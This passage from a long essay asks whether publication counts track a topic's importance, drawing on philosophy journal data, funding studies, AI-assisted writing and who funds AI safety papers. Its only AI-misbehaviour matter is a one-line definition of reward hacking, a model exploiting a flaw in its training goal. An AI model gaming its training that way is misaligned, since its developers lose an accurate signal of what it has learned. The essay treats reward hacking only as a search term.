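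Present harm can also be misleading because successful research reduces it. A vaccine that prevents a disease removes most of its measured burden, which makes the literature on that disease look too large for the problem. That impression can be wrong, as the return of measles in the United States shows. Both considerations are reasons not to rank AI risks only by the harm they have already done, but they aren't arguments against studying deskilling, which may also do much more damage in future than it has so far.

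### Why philosophy has no equivalent of disease burden

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) let researchers compare malaria with depression because both cause observable losses that can be converted into a common unit. An unanswered question in metaphysics usually causes no such loss, and there is no agreed unit for measuring the understanding gained by answering it.

Questions in ethics come closer to having measurable importance, because the answers can affect what people do. But the number of animals on farms can't establish how important the question of animals' moral status is, because that number matters morally only if animals have moral status. Even someone who thinks they do would still have to decide how to compare a chicken's suffering with a person's.

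Measures of disease burden also rely on philosophical judgements about how bad a year of blindness is compared with a year of life lost, and whether a year matters equally at 20 and at 80. Health researchers can adopt a convention and start measuring because most people agree that death and illness are bad. Philosophers have no comparable agreement about what makes a question important, and any convention they adopted would itself be open to philosophical dispute.

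## How topics rise and fall over decades

Journal records show how attention to philosophical questions changes over a century or more. Many of these questions are old, and their importance has probably changed slowly. If a topic's share of papers rises and falls sharply within thirty years, a change in its importance probably doesn't fully explain the pattern.

### Discussion arcs

In *Discussion Arcs for Topics and Philosophers*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) plots "discussion arcs", curves that show how often a term appears in the titles, abstracts and keywords of philosophy articles over time. The data come from the Philosopher's Index, a database of philosophy publications, and cover 1940 to 2025 in five-year periods. For each period, Schwitzgebel divides the number of hits by the number of articles with at least one of nine common words in the title or abstract: "language",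 "epistemology", "mind", "metaphysics", "ethics", "moral", "political", "aesthetics" or "logic".

Raw counts would mislead because the reference set grew from 457 articles in 1940–45 to 33,552 in 2016–20. If a term had 46 hits in 1940–45 and 1,678 in 2016–20, its count would have risen 36-fold while its share of the reference set fell from 10% to 5%. Part of the growth comes from the database, which has fewer abstracts for early articles and so less text to search. Dividing by the size of the reference set roughly corrects for this, but the early figures remain noisy. Five extra articles change a term's share by about one percentage point in 1940–45, while the same change in 2016–20 takes more than 360.

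Ordinary language philosophy, which looked to everyday speech for help with philosophical problems, was a popular subject in the 1960s and later faded. Discussion of "Twin Earth" peaked in the 1990s, although Hilary Putnam had presented the thought experiment in 1975. He imagined a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical make-up. Putnam concluded that "water" means something different there, even if the speakers are the same on the inside, so meaning depends partly on a speaker's surroundings. Someone who judged arguments by paper counts in 1980 would have overlooked this one.

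Philosophical writing about artificial intelligence had a small peak in the late 1980s and has a much larger one now. The recent rise is obviously justified, since people use AI systems far more than they did. But philosophers wrote less about AI in 2000 than in 1988, even though the question of whether a machine could have a mind was about as deep.

Schwitzgebel also charted discussion of the seven philosophers who came top in a 2017 poll, run by Brian Leiter, on the most important Western philosophers of all time. In the early 1940s, "Aristotle" alone had more than a quarter as many hits as the whole reference set, and Plato and Kant had almost as many as Aristotle. The seven's share of discussion has fallen steadily since then, though Kant's has fallen less than Plato's or Aristotle's. Schwitzgebel suspects that the history of philosophy has lost ground to other areas, and that historians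 now study a wider range of people, including women and non-Western philosophers. Both changes could happen without anyone thinking less of Aristotle, and the poll's voters still ranked these seven highest after some seventy years of decline.

The search method may exaggerate the fall. Schwitzgebel searched titles, abstracts and keywords for philosophers' names, but only titles and abstracts for the nine reference words. An article without an abstract could therefore count as a hit for Aristotle because of its keywords but be missing from the reference set. This would inflate the ratios for the 1940s, when abstracts were scarcest.

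### A topic model of twelve journals

Drawing a discussion arc requires knowing which term to search for. Brian Weatherson's *A History of Philosophy Journals, Volume 1* (2022) instead uses a topic model, a statistical method that groups articles by the words they contain. The model covers 32,261 research articles published in twelve leading English-language journals between 1876 and 2013. It works as follows:

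1. The input is a list of how often each word appears in each article, without the order of the words.
2. Weatherson chooses the number of topics. After some experiments, 90 gave the most sensible results.
3. An algorithm searches for 90 sets of word probabilities that, mixed in different proportions, best reproduce the word counts of the articles. One set gives high probabilities to "descartes", "spinoza" and "leibniz".
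4. Each article receives a probability for each of the 90 topics, and these add up to 1.
5. Weatherson reads the results, names the topics and groups them into twelve familiar areas, such as ethics and metaphysics.

In *The Ninety Topics*, a chapter of the book, Weatherson illustrates the probabilities with the eleven articles that the *Philosophical Review* published in 1999. An article on circular reasoning in Descartes has a probability of 0.60 of being in the topic "early modern". One on Leibniz, God and counterfactuals has only 0.22, because much of its vocabulary belongs to other topics. The eleven probabilities add up to 1.68, so early modern philosophy accounts for 15% of the journal that year. A human reader would probably have put three or four articles, or about 30%, in the topic. Across all the journals, early modern philosophy ranks 49th by summed probabilities but 32nd if each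 article counts only towards its most probable topic.

The largest change is the decline of idealism, roughly the view that reality is fundamentally mental. It dominated the journals before the First World War, remained common between the wars and then almost disappeared. A related topic that Weatherson was tempted to call "idealist ethics" fell from an average of 9.6% of each journal in 1913 to 0.4% in 2007, according to the chapter *Life and Value*. Epistemology, the study of knowledge, barely appears in its modern form until well after 1963, when Edmund Gettier published a famous three-page challenge to the standard definition of knowledge.

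Ethics has risen fairly steadily, but mainly because specialist journals became more specialised. The journal *Ethics* overlapped much more with general journals in the 1940s than it does now. The way papers are classified also affects the trends. Social and political philosophy appears to decline in every journal except *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. In *Social and Political*, Weatherson attributes this partly to journals losing interest in history and culture, partly to the model classifying idealist ethics as social and political philosophy, and partly to the 2013 cut-off, which excludes a later boom.

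Areas change much more slowly than the topics inside them. When one topic fades, another from the same area usually takes its place, so a topic's decline is poor evidence that philosophers have lost interest in the area.

The model uses words but not their meanings, so it can treat a new way of writing as a new subject. The clearest case is the topic Weatherson named "ordinary language", the largest of the 90 by summed probabilities. Its most distinctive words include "ask", "certainly", "really", "surely" and "try", and its highest share, 10%, comes in 1884, decades before ordinary language philosophy existed. In *Ordinary Language*, Weatherson concludes that the model found a style as much as a subject. The name can easily mislead readers. *A big-data contribution to the history of philosophy* (2020), a blog commentary on the model, describes ordinary language as the most popular topic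 from the 1950s to the present, although it notes that naming and grouping the topics takes expert judgement.

### Four reasons why a topic fades

A rise and fall in papers shows only that attention changed. The topic may have been a fashion, or philosophers may have solved the problem, continued the work under another name, or rejected an assumption the work relied on. Each explanation predicts different patterns in the rest of the data.

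| Reason for the decline | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Fashion | Authors leave for unrelated topics, no new result or objection explains the timing, and the old questions remain open |
| Solution | Disagreement shrinks before the number of papers does, and papers on other problems keep citing the answer |
| Absorption under another name | Papers using the new name cite the same earlier works, often have the same authors, and multiply as the old name disappears |
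| Loss of a premise | Criticism of a shared assumption peaks before the decline, and other topics that rely on the assumption shrink too |

Absorption into another debate is the easiest explanation to overlook, because a search for the topic's old name will not find the new papers. Putnam's Twin Earth argument about meaning led to a debate over whether people can know their own thoughts without investigating their surroundings. Philosophers can contribute to that debate without mentioning Twin Earth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* lists this question about self-knowledge as one of two main problems for externalism. Weatherson divided some topics more finely and found a group of 48 articles, described in *Semantic Externalism*, whose typical words include "twin" and "water" but also "brains", "vat" and "privileged".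 Many of the group's typical articles are about scepticism and self-knowledge.

Fashion is the hardest explanation to establish, because the main evidence for it is that the other three don't fit. A researcher who finds no solution in the journals may have missed it. More than one explanation can also be true at once. Idealism and idealist ethics declined over the same decades. The loss of a shared premise would explain this, but so would idealists retiring without anyone refuting them.

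### Ordinary language philosophy as a test case

Historians usually say that ordinary language philosophy was dominant in Britain after the Second World War and had nearly disappeared by the end of the 1960s. Porter and Hansen (2023), in *A quantitative history of ordinary language philosophy*, checked this account against Weatherson's articles. They first examined the ten articles that best matched the "ordinary language" topic. Only three practised or criticised ordinary language philosophy, while two others, both from 1997, discussed the best question to ask an all-knowing angel.

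Porter and Hansen therefore used the model to decide what to read, then classified the articles by reading them. They treated each article's 90 probabilities as coordinates and looked for the articles closest to known examples. The ten nearest to a 1961 paper by Gilbert Ryle on "use" and "usage" were all about that subject. They found that ordinary language philosophy arose in the 1940s, peaked between the early 1950s and the late 1960s, and then declined rapidly. They also found a "new wave" after 2000, which includes contextualism and some experimental philosophy. Contextualism holds that what counts as knowing something varies with the conversation, and experimental philosophy tests how people without philosophical training use words and concepts.

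Ordinary language philosophy was a way of approaching many problems. Philosophers still disagree about most of them, including knowledge and perception, so its decline probably doesn't mean that those problems were solved.

Absorption only partly explains the decline of ordinary language philosophy. Contextualists and experimental philosophers continue some of its work under other names, but they appeared about thirty years after the decline. If the approach had simply changed its name, the new papers would have increased as the old ones disappeared. The revival also depends on Porter and Hansen's broad definition, which includes any work that assumes close attention to everyday usage has substantial philosophical benefits. A narrower definition might exclude much of the newer work.

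The usual history suggests that ordinary language philosophy declined because it lost a premise it relied on. Its practitioners often drew conclusions from how odd a sentence sounded. For example, it sounds odd to say that someone tried to lift a cup when lifting it was easy, which might suggest that trying involves difficulty. Paul Grice argued that such remarks can be true and still sound odd, because listeners expect speakers to have a reason for mentioning effort. If this objection ended the movement, criticism should have peaked before the decline. Porter and Hansen's main collection can't show whether it did, because it combines examples of the approach with criticisms of it.

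Word frequencies provide some direct evidence of fashion. "Ask" appeared 635 times per million words in 1961, against an average of 375 for the whole period, and "try" and "tell" peaked within three years of that date. All three words became much less common from the mid-1960s. Philosophers who came to distrust certain inferences because of Grice's argument still had no reason to stop writing "ask". The later revival also suggests that philosophers abandoned the approach before they had exhausted it. The best explanation seems to be that the approach was a fashion that ended partly because of a good objection. If so, the number of papers overstated the approach's promise in 1960 and understated it in 1985.

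### Concentration in large fields

Growth in a field can also weaken the link between publication volume and importance. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014, and 1.8 billion citations between them. They expected large numbers of new papers to entrench old ideas for two reasons. First, overloaded readers and reviewers understand new work by relating it to papers they already know, which encourages authors to stay close to those papers. Second, when many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention and none spreads through the whole field.

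The citation data fit these predictions. When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations and the least-cited half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7% and the bottom half just over 20%. The list of most-cited papers also becomes more stable as fields grow. Across all subjects, the rank correlation between one year's top 50 and the next year's rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

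Chu and Evans also measured disruption, counting a paper as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. The predicted share of disruptive papers is 49% in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000.

Large fields are usually older, so age could explain some of the pattern. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared years within the same subject and controlled for the passage of time. In that comparison, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive top-50 lists by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The headline figures imply a rise of nearly 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so size itself seems to account for little more than a third of that. A stable list of top papers also doesn't prove stagnation. The most-cited paper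 in molecular biology, which describes a method for measuring protein, has held first place since 1982, and biologists have made many discoveries while citing it.

If Chu and Evans are right, a thousand extra papers in a large field represent far fewer than a thousand fresh judgements about what deserves study. When authors cite famous work to get past reviewers, their choices are similarly weak evidence of their own views, even if there is no information cascade. The problem should be worse in machine learning than in philosophy, because machine learning publishes more. Its three leading conferences accepted more than 12,000 papers in 2025, while Schwitzgebel's reference set, which covers all of philosophy, grew by about 6,700 articles a year in 2016–20.

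### AI tools and counts since 2023

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, AI tools have also changed how many papers each researcher writes. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They trained a detector to recognise the vocabulary of abstracts rewritten by a language model, and treated an author's first flagged abstract as the start of AI use. They compared each such author's output before and after that date with that of similar authors whose work wasn't flagged.

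AI use was associated with 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on the biology archive bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. The increase was largest, at up to 89.3%, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably because many of them write in a second language. These figures may overstate the effect, because someone in a productive period posts more abstracts and so has more chances of being flagged as an AI user. But the data end in mid-2024, and today's models can do far more of the work than the models available then.

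A 60% rise in output per person can't explain the growth of AI safety, because safety papers at the three main conferences increased almost tenfold between 2023 and 2026. Smaller differences between topics are much less reliable. Suppose two topics each have 100 researchers who used to write two papers a year each, and AI raises a user's output by 50%. If 80 researchers on one topic use AI and 20 on the other do, the topics will produce 280 and 220 papers a year. The first will look 27% larger, although the same number of people work on each.

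A paper that took less effort to write is also weaker evidence that its author considers the topic important. When a problem becomes easier to start working on, it also attracts more people regardless of its value, as in Bergstrom and colleagues' model. Peer review may remove some of the extra papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted ones. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal. Counts of accepted papers are therefore probably less inflated than counts of preprints, though a conference that accepts a fixed share of submissions will still publish more when submissions rise.

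AI could also change which topics researchers choose. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, most of them from before the spread of language models. Scientists who used AI methods published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't. To compare the range of topics, the researchers mapped the papers in a mathematical space where those on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of papers using AI covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers. The best explanation they found was that AI is easiest to apply to topics that already have plenty of data.

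The 4.63% figure compares AI-based papers with conventional ones and doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so their effect on the total range of topics must have been small so far. Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI-based study cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same conventional study. They link this to overlapping work by researchers who don't know about each other, which would increase the number of papers on a topic without adding much knowledge.

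*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that language models have narrowed research much. It compares random pairs of papers from each year between 2015 and 2025, using 2.5 million full texts. The average similarity hardly changed in physics and mathematics. Computer science papers became steadily more alike, but this began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. An apparent narrowing in biology and medicine came mostly from standard passages about licences and authors' contributions. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors cited a somewhat wider range of work after adopting AI, including more books and less famous papers, though people can cite more widely even as the range of topics they write about narrows.

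Bekkerman and colleagues found that the number of papers in computer science and physics grew faster after 2022, which they associate with language models. In mathematics, the number grew strongly only in Asia, where the rise began long before 2022. A comparison across subjects that starts in 2023 will therefore favour those where AI raised output most.

Changes in vocabulary can also be mistaken for changes in topic. Bekkerman and colleagues identified 796 common words whose use surged after 2022, and others, such as "delve", whose use rose and fell within about two years. A topic model trained on recent papers could group articles by these words and count the group as a new subject, as Weatherson's model did with "ask" and "surely".

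Neither Hao and colleagues nor Bekkerman and colleagues included philosophy, so the SSRN figure is the closest available evidence for it. Many philosophy journals publish a roughly fixed number of articles a year, so if philosophers write more because of AI, those journals will mostly reject more papers. The extra papers will appear in preprint archives and in journals that can expand.

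## How funders, companies and editors change what is published

The influence of funders, companies and editors on publication volume is hard to measure because they may be responding to importance themselves. If a foundation funds work on a problem that researchers would have taken up anyway because of its urgency, funding and publications will rise together even though the money made no difference. Importance is then a confound, a third factor that raises both. To isolate the effect of money, researchers have to compare people who received it with similar people who missed out for reasons unrelated to the topic.

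### The price of a change of topic

The US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest funder of biomedical research, often lets scientists propose their own projects. It also issues calls for work on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each call. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to switch topics.

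Myers first measured how similar each funding call was to each scientist's earlier papers. The software scored two documents as similar if both made heavy use of terms that are rare elsewhere. A statistical model then related the decision to apply to this similarity, the money on offer and the number of rivals a scientist could expect. Comparing the effects of similarity and money shows how much extra money makes up for a less familiar topic. The model includes rivals because a generous call attracts more applicants, which lowers each one's chance of winning and makes the money seem less attractive than it is. In one version, allowing for expected competition raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%.

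The data covered 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and about one in 1,800 led to an application. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity (standard deviation is a measure of typical spread) raised the chance of applying about four times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

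An early version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a project of average similarity would test a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. The virologist would need the prospect of about four times as much money to prefer the second project.

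Myers (2019) estimated in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* that it would cost roughly $4 million to get a scientist to change topic by 30%, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grant types. Scientists often make changes of that size, so the estimate presumably applies to changes they wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

Myers also followed the applicants after the NIH had made its decisions. Whether a proposal succeeds depends partly on budget limits unrelated to its quality, so equally good proposals can have different chances. This natural experiment largely removes the confound, because winners and losers had applied to work on similar topics. Winners of targeted grants published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. A topic's paper count can therefore rise for a few years after a targeted grant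 and then fall, even though the topic's importance hasn't changed.

Scientists have good reasons to keep working on familiar topics. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less likely they are to get the results published. The pattern held across fields and career stages, and for researchers who turned to COVID-19. When researchers move into a new topic, the number of papers published on it may therefore understate how many have joined.

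Myers's prices apply to biomedical scientists, for whom a single piece of equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. Philosophers who change subjects have no laboratories to refit, but they would still lose some of the benefit of their years of specialization. New doctoral students have much less to lose, so funders can probably change a field's mix of topics more cheaply by paying newcomers than by persuading established researchers to switch.

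Targeted money doesn't necessarily pull research away from important problems. NIH staff told Myers that they choose subjects partly for political reasons, since members of Congress ask for research on particular diseases. Hegde and Sampat, cited by Myers, found that lobbying by disease groups drives many of these requests, but that lobbying tends to be greater for diseases with a higher burden and better scientific prospects. Staff also use calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Whether targeted money brings paper counts closer to importance depends on how well the funder chooses subjects. Myers's estimates measure how far money moves scientists, but they can't show whether it has brought paper counts closer to importance.

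### The National Science Foundation and philosophy of science

Philosophy has no experiment like this, but historians have argued in detail about the influence of one funder. From the 1950s, American philosophers of science wrote less about the social, moral and political side of science. In 2019 Krist Vaesen and Joel Katzav argued that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) was partly responsible. Its programme for the history and philosophy of science began in 1958, and logical empiricists, members of a movement that studied the logical structure of scientific theories, advised it. Vaesen and Katzav argue that these advisers used grants to promote a philosophy of science that left out social values. They also suggest that the editors of two journals had a similar effect, and that the political climate was at most an indirect cause.

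Dewulf replies in *The Institutional Stabilization of Philosophy of Science* that there is no evidence of any such exclusion. In 1952 Hans Reichenbach, a leading logical empiricist, sent the NSF a list of the field's important topics, and one of its two headings was the relations between science and society. In a 1958 report, the NSF defended the new programme as a way to make scientists aware of how their work relates to other human activities.

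The most direct evidence is a worksheet that the philosopher Ernest Nagel, one of the advisers, used at an NSF meeting in March 1959. It lists four proposals in philosophy of science, two that could count as socially engaged (on variables in social science and on human evolution) and two that could not (on the concepts of physics and on metamathematics). Nagel rejected one proposal from each pair.

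The worksheet makes a blanket ban unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a bias. An adviser who rejected half of all proposals, whatever their subject, would produce this split 25% of the time. One who rejected 80% of socially engaged proposals and 40% of the rest would produce it 15% of the time. The split is therefore less than twice as likely with the unbiased adviser as with the biased one.

Better evidence may no longer exist, because the NSF kept no public record of the meetings and most of the people involved didn't preserve the reports they wrote. Dewulf is right that nobody has found a proposal rejected for being about society, but most of the documents that would record such a rejection are missing. The advisers' own interests are weak evidence. Three of the first five never published on the social side of science, but that doesn't show they thought it irrelevant. In 1960 a fourth, Grover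 Maxwell, planned a project with Herbert Feigl on ethics in an age of science, but they apparently published nothing from it.

Dewulf also argues that there was hardly anyone to exclude. He examines 14 of the philosophers Vaesen and Katzav had listed as working on social questions and never receiving NSF support. Four had each published one relevant paper in the journal *Philosophy of Science* during the 1950s, which nobody else had ever cited. Six had never published in the journal. Of the remaining four, Sidney Hook had turned to politics and Philip Wiener to the history of ideas, and Dewulf finds no sign that the other two suffered because of their interest in social questions. When the field held its first separate conference in 1968, nobody submitted a paper on such a question.

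A list of people who received no grants is weak evidence of bias unless those people applied. But the 1968 conference doesn't support Dewulf's argument much either, because it took place nine years after the alleged exclusion began, and philosophers who had learned to expect rejection would also have sent nothing.

Dewulf's own explanation is that when philosophy of science became a profession, around 1959, young philosophers could take Carl Hempel's work on the logic of explanation as a model, but no work on science and society had the same standing. Otto Neurath, who had brought a social and historical approach to the movement, had died in 1945. Philipp Frank, who continued that approach, had little opportunity to influence graduate students in philosophy.

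Katzav and Vaesen (2022), in *The rise of logical empiricist philosophy of science*, answer that philosophy of science was already a profession. A 1935 survey of American philosophy treated it as a field of its own, and a 1937 textbook served the many courses universities were then developing. Katzav and Vaesen name 29 academic philosophers who made it a main area of research at some point between about 1910 and 1950. One of them, Morris Cohen, published a book in 1931 that covers measurement, laws of nature and confirmation as well as ethical and political questions.

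This weakens Dewulf's claim that the discipline had yet to form. It is weaker evidence that many people were still working on social questions when the NSF programme began, because the list covers four decades and includes specialists in other parts of the field. Katzav and Vaesen maintain that such work still had a substantial presence in the 1950s and 1960s.

Much of the disagreement depends on who counts as a philosopher of science. Dewulf leaves out people who took no part in the field's debates and didn't cite one another. Katzav and Vaesen object that a definition fitted to the later profession would still leave historians to explain why one group of philosophers who studied science displaced another. The dispute resembles the one over which papers count as AI safety.

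On balance, the archives contain better evidence of a change in professional standards than of a campaign against social questions. But both accounts attribute the fall in papers to outside factors, whether biased advisers, stricter standards or a lack of models to imitate, and neither suggests that science mattered less to society in 1965 than in 1950. The earlier volume may also have been misleading, because it included papers that nobody cited and that added little to the debate.

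### When journals change editors

Editors leave more evidence than grant advisers do, because anyone can read what they published. William Malisoff founded *Philosophy of Science* in 1934 as a meeting place for philosophers, scientists and interested lay readers. After Malisoff died in 1947, Reichenbach and several allies tried to take over the journal, but supporters of C. West Churchman outnumbered them at the meeting that decided its future. Churchman kept the journal open to non-specialists. Adolf Grünbaum, one of the younger logical empiricists, complained about Churchman's policy of removing all technical material from manuscripts. The journal's many papers on science and society in the 1950s were therefore partly the result of Churchman's taste.

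In 1958 C. J. Ducasse, the new president of the association that ran the journal, began looking for Churchman's successor. He wrote to Churchman that the journal had room for articles on subjects such as the sociology of science, but not for "half-bake or amateurish stuff". Richard Rudner took over in 1959 and appointed a board of professional philosophers. According to Dewulf, none of them had a scholarly interest in the place of science in society.

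Ducasse's letter is good evidence that the reformers wanted to raise quality and had no objection to the subject. But editors judge quality partly by the standards of work they know, so a board with no specialists in a subject may reject more papers on it without meaning to.

Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *On the emergence of American analytic philosophy*, compared the contents of another journal, *The Philosophical Review*, with its changes of editor. They concluded that analytic philosophy, which relies on logic and the close analysis of concepts, came to dominate in America partly because the journal's editors promoted it. In later work they describe a wider pattern between 1925 and 1969, beginning with the British journal *Mind*, in which analytic philosophers took control of leading journals and published fewer works of speculative philosophy, which tries to build general theories of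 reality that go beyond the sciences. According to Katzav and Vaesen, speculative philosophers welcomed a variety of approaches and so had themselves given analytic philosophers positions at the journals.

An editor can change a journal's mix of topics even if nobody changes what they write. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a year from each of two schools of philosophy and publishes ten from each. If a new editor publishes 15 from one school and five from the other, the second school's share of the journal falls from 50% to 25%. Its share would also fall to 25% if the journal kept accepting a tenth of each school's papers but the second school sent in only a third as many as the first. Records of rejected papers would show which had happened. One such list survives from the 1968 conference, and most of the papers on it were about epistemology, metaphysics and logic. That suggests the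 organisers cared more about separating their field from the rest of philosophy than about keeping social questions out.

Some philosophers with institutional power opposed analytic philosophy. In *The Analytic Turn in American Philosophy* (2025), Sander Verhaegh describes how senior philosophers at Princeton, Yale and Columbia used hiring and tenure decisions to promote "humanistic" approaches, although "scientific" philosophy was popular with their students. The analytic movement grew at these universities after its fiercest opponents retired. This is compatible with Katzav and Vaesen's account, because some people may have held the movement back while others promoted it. But it makes it more plausible that demand from younger philosophers caused the change, and editors may have been responding to that demand as well as creating it.

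*The Philosophical Review* is one of the twelve journals in Weatherson's topic model, so changes of editor may explain part of the decline in idealism that the model shows. The editors presumably promoted analytic philosophy because they thought it was better philosophy, much as funders pay for topics they consider important. To decide whether this made the journals a better or worse guide to importance, we would have to judge the philosophy itself.

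### Who is behind AI safety papers

The conference tracker has some of the best data on funding for AI safety research. It searched the opening pages and acknowledgements of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check each match. About 600 papers had a verified connection to at least one of them. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, is credited in 120 papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund is credited in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight.

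Most of the additional safety papers had no listed organisation or funder behind them, which suggests that dedicated funding did not directly cause most of the field's growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a listed organisation or funder (56%). In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did (16%). Papers without either rose from four to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the increase. The tracker's makers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

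These figures are strong evidence against the simple claim that dedicated money pays for most AI safety papers at these conferences. But there are several ways in which money could still have affected the count:

- **Early grants:** funders may have paid for the first methods, tests and training programmes, which other researchers then used. MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, led 48 papers, more than any other organisation on the list. A former fellow who now publishes from an ordinary university department may not appear to have any connection with it.
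- **University and government money:** the list covers bodies concerned with safety, so it presumably misses ordinary salaries and general science grants. The people who award these also have priorities, and may follow fashions.
- **Company money:** Google DeepMind has an author on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Companies also release the models that many other researchers study, so they can affect the choice of topic without paying anyone.

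Funders could also affect the number of papers on one topic much more than the total. Control has only nine papers at these conferences, so a single grant might account for most of them. Dedicated organisations publish a good deal outside conferences, so their share of all safety research is probably higher than 16%.

The acknowledgements may also overstate the effect of money. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for 120 papers because it considers the risks serious, but some researchers who share that view would have written their papers anyway. Separating the effect of funding from that of concern about the risks requires a change in funding unrelated to the risks.

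The growth outside dedicated organisations is slightly better evidence of importance than growth inside them would be, because it suggests that people are choosing the subject without being paid specifically to study it. However, a fashion for studying chat models would produce much the same growth.

### What companies study and what they leave out

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the publications of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those of six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors at several institutions, they divided credit for it among those institutions. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the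 universities', so companies don't neglect the subject as a whole.

Companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and testing, mostly before a model's release, while research on ethics and bias now comes mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for keywords on eight subjects that matter once people are using a product. They found that these subjects accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, and concluded that companies severely neglect them.

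The universities published more than twice as many papers on generative AI overall (3,578 against 1,527, after dividing up shared papers), so rates give a fairer comparison than totals:

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
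| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Behaviour, including flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Companies publish on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, which fits a commercial explanation, since customers want correct answers. They publish on medicine and misinformation at little more than a third of the universities' rate. The rates for behaviour and disclosure are nearly the same, and the numbers are too small for the remaining differences to mean much. Neither group published anything on addiction to AI or relationships with it. A company's wish to avoid embarrassing findings can't directly explain why universities didn't publish on these subjects either.

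Access to data may explain part of the gap at universities. Companies hold records of how people use their products and rarely share them, which makes harms to users much harder for outsiders to study. A company can therefore reduce the number of university papers on a topic as well as its own. The companies' papers are also cited more, with an average of 78 citations each against 22 for the universities' papers. This fits Chalkidis and Søgaard's suspicion that academics follow the companies' agenda, though Strauss and colleagues didn't test it.

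The keyword counts are approximate. The search terms for behaviour include "reward-hacking", which has little to do with influence on users and usually means that a model exploits a flaw in its training goal. Only 26% of the papers on medicine were about safety or reliability. The contrast between companies and universities is also weaker within testing. An estimated 15% to 35% of papers there dealt substantively with products in use, and these were split roughly evenly between the two groups.

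Published papers may also be a poor guide to what companies investigate. Google DeepMind published much less research in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons. If a company publishes few papers on a topic, it may do little research on it or may keep its results private.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and to what they call "x-risk" ideology, a focus on unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. Unlike commercial incentives, concern about catastrophe is a judgement about importance. People who accept Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk would expect well-informed researchers to spend more time on alignment than on advertising, so they would see the companies' emphasis on alignment as evidence that publication volume sometimes follows importance. People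 who think present harms matter more will see the same papers as a distortion.

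## Heavily published problems that critics call trivial

A problem can attract more papers than it deserves simply because it is convenient to write about, even without pressure from funders, companies or editors. Critics have said this about large literatures in both philosophy and machine learning.

### Dennett's invented chess game

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes many projects in contemporary philosophy as "artifactual puzzles of no abiding significance" in *Higher-order truths about chmess* (2006), an essay for graduate students.

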